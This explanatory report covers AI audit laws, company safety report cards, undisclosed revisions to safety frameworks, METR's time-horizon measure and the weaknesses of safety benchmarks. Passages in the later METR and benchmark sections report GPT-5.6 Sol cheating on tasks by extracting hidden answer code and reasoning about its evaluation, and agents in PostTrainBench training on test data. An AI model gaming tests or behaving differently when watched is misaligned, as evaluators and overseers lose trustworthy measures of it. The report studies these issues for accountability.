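Illinois has gone further than New York City on hiring. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). In July it became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

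Governor JB Pritzker signed that law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor must check every year whether they comply. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and for publishing the report.

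The proposals that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026 are more ambitious, but they are recommendations, with no legal force. The two designs deal with New York's weaknesses in different ways:

| Weakness in New York | Illinois SB 315 | Brundage and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Computing power and revenue determine coverage | Government purchasing rules and insurance would encourage audits |
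| Results are scattered and hard to compare | Sets rules for publishing audit reports | Reports would follow a standard structure |
| Enforcement depends on complaints from people who know little | Developers register with the state, and staff can report concerns anonymously | Auditors would monitor systems continuously, and a new body would police the auditors |
| Applicants can rarely act on a ratio | Largely leaves the public to judge | Boards, and sometimes regulators, would get full reports with recommendations |

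SB 315's biggest improvement on New York's law is how it decides who is covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the fullest duties fall on developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A company can't avoid these duties by describing its use of the model differently. The audit duty also falls on the company that built the system, so the auditor doesn't have to get information from a vendor through one of its customers.

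But Illinois's SB 315, like New York City's law, sets no standard for how safe a product must be. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and lets investors judge it. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own stated protocols, so a developer could pass more easily by promising less. This is a serious limitation because several leading companies have already weakened their pledges. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover outside standards too, which would make it harder to pass by making weak promises.

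They also address the quality of the audits, which New York largely left to the auditors. They propose four levels of assurance, so readers can tell how much an auditor verified and how much it took on trust. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access to confidential information. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. To protect auditors' independence, they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

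Finally, they want an audit's conclusions to expire when the system changes enough to undermine them. New York lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, and Illinois will also require annual audits. A developer can change a model substantially within weeks, so for much of that year a published audit might describe a system no longer in use.

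## Report cards on AI companies

Report cards compare AI developers with one another, whereas auditors in Illinois will check each developer against its own promises. Report cards usually come from outside the companies and have no legal force. The two best known are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score how much companies disclose. Companies have answered questions and released information in response to both. There is far less evidence that a low grade has changed how a company builds or releases its models, and the companies with the highest safety grades weakened some of their main promises while the institute was grading them.

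### How the AI Safety Index is made

The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from policy documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and system cards (developers' reports on the tests they ran on a model). They also survey the companies. The April 2026 survey had 35 questions, many about things companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers.

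Staff then sort the evidence under indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, not on a curve, so every company could fail. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. One could care mostly about whether a company tests if its models help people make biological weapons, and another about whether outsiders check the tests.

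The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Because every domain counts equally, the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's grades ranged from a D+ for existential safety to a B+ for information sharing, and its average of 2.66 was just below a B-.

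### Grades from 2024 to 2026

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in November 2024, seven experts assessed six companies. In the second, in July 2025, six experts assessed seven companies. *AI安全指数*, a Chinese website's copy of the second edition, lists a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind. In December 2025, eight experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, and in July 2026, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators.

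| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta's score rose. Some of these changes are too small to be meaningful. For example, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. If six experts grade a domain and one of them marks a company a full letter lower, the domain score falls by 1/6 of a point and the overall score by 1/36, or about 0.03. Two experts had left the panel since December and one had joined, so a change of that size could easily reflect who was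 grading.

The larger drops are hard to interpret too. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got lower grades for governance in July than in December. All four companies may have got worse within seven months, or the experts may have become less forgiving of missing evidence. The July experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some thought there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

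The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. A company's grade in that domain could therefore rise or fall without any change in its conduct, because the experts were now considering a lawsuit or a defence contract that the earlier edition did not cover.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. A developer gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses adequately. Items include the computing power and water used in training, any overlap between training data and test questions, and the company's policy on protecting whistleblowers. The researchers define each item, note what qualifies, and give an example of a satisfactory answer, so a company can see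 why it lost a point.

The score measures openness, not safety, so a developer could earn the point for publishing its risk tests even if its model did badly on them.

There have been three rounds, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare:

| Round | Companies | Who supplied the information | Average | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
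| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources, and companies could dispute their scores | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote their own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports, and researchers gathered the information on six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies earn points for previously unpublished facts by putting them in a public report. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items, and every company returning from the first round disclosed something new. These disclosures are the clearest effect of any report card on AI companies, because the companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request.

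The fall in 2025 is harder to explain. The researchers rewrote the items and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which tied for last place with 14 points. The new companies can't account for the whole drop, because OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new items probably account for some of those losses, since companies might not yet have published information that the researchers had only just started asking for. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions from training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

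Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into answering. Wan and colleagues point out that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Mistral wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain much of its drop in score. Anthropic also stopped writing one but lost only five points, so a company that already publishes a lot may lose little by not preparing a report.

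Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking could get the lowest-ranked companies to catch up but give the leaders little reason to improve.

### What companies did after the grades

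Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, has pointed to survey participation as a sign that companies care about the index. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that four of the five American companies, all but Meta, had answered by December 2025. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five companies had taken part for the first time. This seems wrong about xAI, because the institute's 2026 report implies that xAI had answered before. In July 2026 the number was still five, out of nine companies instead of eight, because Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out.

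Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions." This is the publisher's own account, and outsiders can't check it. Answering a survey takes a company little effort and can help its grade directly, since taking part is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Meta's information-sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+.

The institute's recommendations offer a better test, because it tells each company what to improve and then grades it again.

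| Recommendation in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Meta should answer the survey | It answered |
| Meta should improve its risk tests | It ran more tests, and its grade rose from D to D+ |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should make their danger thresholds measurable | The institute repeated the advice to all three |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind should lobby less against state safety laws | Reviewers still found both more hostile to regulation than Anthropic |
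| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba should publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy | None of them had |
| xAI should broaden its risk tests | One reviewer found "gaping holes" |

Meta improved the most, but it had also changed its leadership, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk afterwards. The other companies mostly did not carry out the harder recommendations. Publishing a whistleblower policy should take much less than seven months, though that is a short time to rebuild a testing programme.

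Anthropic's whistleblower policy is perhaps the most plausible case of the index helping to get a document published. In December the institute credited Anthropic with sharing details of the policy and promising to release a public version, and by July the company had published it. However, a California law that protects whistleblowers took effect in January, which could also explain the publication. Tegmark's own example was Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind had described that policy to the institute, but in July the institute still counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published one.

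Companies have said little in public about their grades. When reporters asked about the December edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advanced, xAI replied "Legacy media lies," and the other six companies did not immediately respond. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* describes xAI's reply as seemingly automated, so it is poor evidence of what anyone there thought, especially since xAI had filled in the survey for that edition.

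Mistral gave a more substantial answer in July, telling Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because their customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to grading such developers only on built-in controls, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pause pledges, which is the strongest evidence against the index's influence. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B-, apparently because the experts gave more weight to the framework's detail, which they judged the greatest of the nine companies', than to the weakened pledge.

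### Legal deadlines

Five of the graded companies published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

California's law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

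The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that signs must keep a safety framework and review it at least once a year. It must also send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. California, by contrast, requires companies to inform the public.

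The order of events makes the law the more likely explanation for the fuller frameworks. The index also probably did little to bring the frameworks about, because leading developers had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would write them. The institute published its first grades six months later.

Comparing graded and ungraded companies supports the same conclusion. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Two of them, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver, released new versions in 2026 although neither was in the institute's last two report cards. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral received grades but had no framework. A grade was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to get a company to publish one.

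Anthropic's separate compliance framework provides documentary evidence too. In it, the company commits to explaining material updates within 30 days, in wording that Zhu says follows the California statute almost exactly.

The law probably explains most of the new paperwork, but report cards may have influenced the law. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers drew on their 2023 index for the AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. They are describing their own influence, and confirming it would take drafting records or testimony from the legislators. If they are right, some disclosures that companies now make because of the law are partly the result of a report card.

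### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

A company can publish its framework as required and still make it hard for readers to see what has changed. In a September 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens. Seven of the twelve developers had released at least two versions of their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

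The first step was to match each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and record which commitments the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added. A change counted as material if it affected who must act, what the commitment covers, what triggers it, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and counted the change as announced if a reader would learn from it that this particular commitment had changed in this direction. Zhu counted the change as partly announced if the company mentioned only the general type of commitment, for example in a changelog entry stating that safeguard requirements are now less prescriptive, without listing which ones. If the company didn't mention even the type, Zhu counted the change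 as silent.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. Zhu calculated two rates:

Lenient rate: 118 / 392 = 30 percent

Strict rate: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. One came in June 2026, after SB 53 took effect. That alone doesn't establish a breach, because the law does not define a material modification.

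Some of the unannounced changes mattered. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by whether a model could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version drops the example and the dates and refers only to "historical rates", though the company had announced that it "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to its discretion, and its twelve-item changelog omits this change. Companies also changed the text of a file nine times without giving it a new version number, and two of those changes were material.

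Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 percent, weakened, removed or relocated them. The 306 changes exclude 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48 percent. But a new commitment may be worth much less than one a company dropped, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

Companies were also less clear about the commitments they had weakened. By the strict measure, readers could not identify 70 percent of these from the companies' accounts, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakened commitments, since the people who write changelogs may prefer to describe what they have added.

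The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made a first pass through the commitments, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded them independently. When other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or partly announced, but rarely about whether it was silent. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent one. The 64 percent figure also drops to 49 percent if one counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

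SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before it took effect and 67 percent for the five after, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. The law requires companies to justify a revision, but they can do so in general terms without listing every change. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but not of its largest, which made 86 material changes.

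Auditors who read only a company's current framework would not notice that it had once promised more.

### Are report cards useful?

The best argument for report cards is that they put scattered facts side by side. Few customers or legislators will read nine companies' policies, but they can see in a report card that five of the nine have published safety frameworks. Repeated editions also create a public record of what each company promised and disclosed, which makes it easier to notice when a company later promises or discloses less. The Future of Life Institute told a wide audience about the weakened pause pledges in July 2026, and nobody could have shown that the companies had once promised more without a record of their earlier frameworks.

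The two indexes rate some companies differently, which shows how much the results depend on what the graders choose to measure. DeepSeek got an F from the institute's experts but finished in the middle group for transparency. The transparency researchers avoid some of this subjectivity by scoring each item separately, but someone still had to choose the items, and reporting water use earns as many points as reporting risk tests. The institute's experts can give more weight to serious dangers, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed or whose priorities decided a close grade.

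Under both methods, companies tend to get credit for their documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It can't directly assess how well a company protects its models from theft, for instance, because companies rarely disclose that.

The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and it recruited public figures to sign an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. If all ten counted equally, these two could add at most about 0.13 points to an overall score of up to 4. That would have been enough to give Anthropic a B-, but not enough to give a failing company a good grade. Z.ai got a D- even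 though its chief executive signed the statement.

A more serious concern, which Axios points out, is that several of the experts already shared the institute's worries about advanced AI. This may have made them stricter about existential safety, where no company got better than a D+. It matters less for findings that anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a framework. Zhu suggests that anyone who grades a framework should state which version the grade applies to and grade it again when the company revises it.

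## METR's time horizon and the safety benchmarks few people use

The best-known measurement of AI models is a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The chart tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Investors, forecasters and journalists study each update. Researchers have also published about 200 benchmarks specifically to measure safety, but often don't know whether anyone uses them.

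### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite had 228 tasks for most of 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the length would be two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

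An AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it work through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100 percent success on very short tasks and falls towards zero on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

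where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with h = 60 minutes and b = 1:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of one hour but an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. If this model also solved nearly all the four-hour tasks, METR could tell that its horizon was long but not how long.

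### The latest values and their limits

METR published most of these values when it enlarged the suite in January 2026. It corrected a calculation error in March, so the older figures are approximate. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
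| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the suite has few long tasks. In January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that none was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

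Adding and removing tasks also changed the trend. Since 2023, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 165 days when measured on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, although the horizons of the leading models of 2025 were in that range.

Equal steps on METR's time horizon chart may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon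 so readers can see how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI.

Cheating made the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model exploited bugs or broke the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depends on how METR treats these attempts:

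| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

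In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives secondhand figures from The Information, which reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

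The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The long-run increase in the time horizon is much more certain than any single estimate. The horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. If GPT-4's true horizon were twice the estimate and Opus 4.6's were half, the increase would still be about 50-fold. However, this increase applies only to tasks like those in METR's suite.

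### Who uses the number

Forecasters have used the time horizon most directly. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, used it in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." *The “Length” of “Horizons”* says the US Vice President was among the millions who read, watched or heard the forecast. The forecast exposed the Vice President to the benchmark indirectly, and he may have paid no attention to it.

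Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks. This suggests that government advisers also take the chart seriously, but citing it in a review doesn't commit any government to a policy.

The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's scores on METR's time horizon chart, and that Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or speeding up. It also links hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and data centres to hopes that the chart's trend will keep rising. This is weak evidence that the chart caused the spending, because the companies had other good commercial reasons to build data centres.

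METR's June evaluation was more closely tied to a specific decision. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, because the time horizon itself was too uncertain. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

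All of this is evidence of attention, but none of it is a law, a regulator's order or a company's release decision with a time horizon as its stated reason. Such a document may exist, especially inside a company. For now, the chart's use looks conceptual. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the chart as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal."

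### Common misreadings

Many people have drawn stronger conclusions from the chart than it supports. In a January 2026 note, one of the measure's main authors listed several misunderstandings (METR, 2026), and METR's website corrects some of the same ones.

| Misreading | METR's correction |
| --- | --- |
| A model with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours | The hours are a person's, and AI agents are usually several times faster |
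| It can do any job that takes a person 12 hours | Most of the tasks involve software, and horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter |
| People can hand it any task shorter than its horizon | Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more |
| A doubled horizon means twice as much automation | The remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix |
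| A model 10 percent ahead of its rival is better | The error bars are much wider than that |

The human times also come from people who are new to the work. An engineer who has spent years on a program could finish many jobs faster than an equally skilled contractor who has never seen it, so a two-hour task in the suite may take that engineer less time.

These corrections seem to have reached fewer people than the chart. A month after the note, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had made the much narrower finding that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to treating the original study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would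 arrive within five years.

METR may be partly to blame. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the technical report's careful qualifications but argues that METR's blog and social media posts left them out. People who saw only those posts would have had little reason to suspect that the result was so limited.

OpenAI has since published data on real work in *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. If models could complete week-long tasks of every kind half the time, they should succeed on far more than half of these shorter tasks.

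In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that the chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. This is a good objection to using the chart to predict when AI will automate research. It is a weaker objection to METR's measurement, because METR had already found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's estimates also cover its own tasks, so they can't be compared directly with METR's.

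### Safety benchmarks without a known audience

METR's chart had several advantages in reaching a wide audience. Anyone can understand an hour of work, the trend covers years of models, and METR keeps adding new ones. The chart also measures what AI companies sell, so investors have a reason to look at it even if they don't care about safety. Few safety benchmarks have all these advantages.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks and whose work concerned subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). The interviewees thought safety benchmarks should help people track progress and compare models, and one wanted them to hold developers accountable. But they were unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, or at all. One interviewee had posted a benchmark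 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any company had adopted it.

Industry participants said that companies need safety evaluations to make important decisions, but that they did not use published benchmarks for this. They relied on internal tests that drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies rarely share these tests, so outsiders can't check whether they are better than the published benchmarks.

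Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. The others had no plans to, mostly because it would take too much time and money. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive when he heard nothing about its use. This could become self-reinforcing, since companies have less reason to adopt an outdated benchmark, which gives its developer even less reason to update it. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards agency such as NIST could collect feedback from companies and pass it on to developers.

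Five interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and social media, and they warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent. This probably doesn't explain the main finding, because admitting that you don't know whether anyone uses your work doesn't make you look competent. A benchmark can also have users its developer never hears from. The participants did not specialise in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and companies may treat tests of those dangers differently.

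*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Solanke classed only seven as popular, meaning that they are standard in the field or heavily cited by researchers, so the count is weak evidence about use by companies or regulators. Solanke also found that 137 of the benchmarks had stale code repositories, which fits what the interviewed developers said about maintenance.

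The catalogue also shows why readers may struggle to compare results. Three benchmarks report a "safety score", but one measures whether a model keeps forbidden information secret, another how safely it treats different users, and the third whether it follows medical safety standards. A high refusal rate is good if the requests are harmful, but a high "over-refusal rate" on OR-Bench is bad because it counts refusals of safe requests. An official who compared the two numbers could easily prefer the worse model. Solanke proposes that every benchmark come with a standard entry that states what each metric means, who or what judges the answers, and how the benchmark combines them. Solanke doesn't count how often benchmarks across the catalogue use the same or similar names for different measures.

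### Why a safety score can mislead

Even a clearly defined score may have little to do with harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for known, predefined risks. In 79 percent, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Under that scoring, a rude reply and detailed help with a poisoning can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

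A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. To estimate real exposure, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying two figures:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05 percent of requests and sexual content 5.93 percent. The formula gives 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011 for self-harm, or about one request in 90,000, and 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.009 for sexual content, or about one in 110. (Yu and colleagues print 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but the estimated exposure differs about 800-fold. One answer that encourages self-harm could still do more damage than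 many sexual stories, so Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to measure severity as well.

Older benchmarks are often saturated, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Three of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed called this a common reason for abandoning a benchmark. METR had a similar problem when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks. The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in November, although this can change what the benchmark measures. Li and colleagues want companies and academics to agree on when to update or retire a benchmark, so that people don't keep citing scores that are no longer informative.

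Training to the test can raise a model's score without making the model safer. One of the interviewed developers said a question is valid only until somebody shares it, because published questions end up in training data. He therefore estimates an expiry date for each dataset and plans to replace it. Keeping questions secret prevents this kind of leak, but companies can still train models on similar tasks. METR's author says companies train models extensively on tasks a computer can grade, and benchmarks mostly consist of such tasks. A model can become very good at them without improving as much at ordinary work. Testers would need tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, and the author says these are hard to create.

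An AI agent may also cheat on the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark in Solanke's catalogue that tests how well agents can improve other models, some agents trained on the test data or downloaded models that somebody else had already improved. PostTrainBench includes checks for cheating in its scoring. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for cheating, and in June it published the result under each way of counting cheating, so readers could see that the headline figure depended on a judgment call.

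A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being watched. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour to look safer. The model cheated often, but METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was fairly easy to see, because a company that catches obvious misconduct may also catch more serious misconduct. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

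METR supports OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. It also favours monitoring models while company staff use them for real work. A normal pre-release test doesn't let an outside tester confirm that this monitoring works, because confirming it would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

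Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on the problem by Ren and colleagues, "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" For example, a benchmark might test whether a chatbot gives correct warnings about mixing medicines. A larger model would probably score higher because it knows more about medicine, even if its developer had done no safety work. The developer could then advertise the higher score as evidence of its commitment to safety.

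The same model may have become more dangerous in other ways. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 has far more knowledge than GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but can also produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. GPT-2 might look safe on a test of weapons advice only because it lacks the ability to give useful answers.

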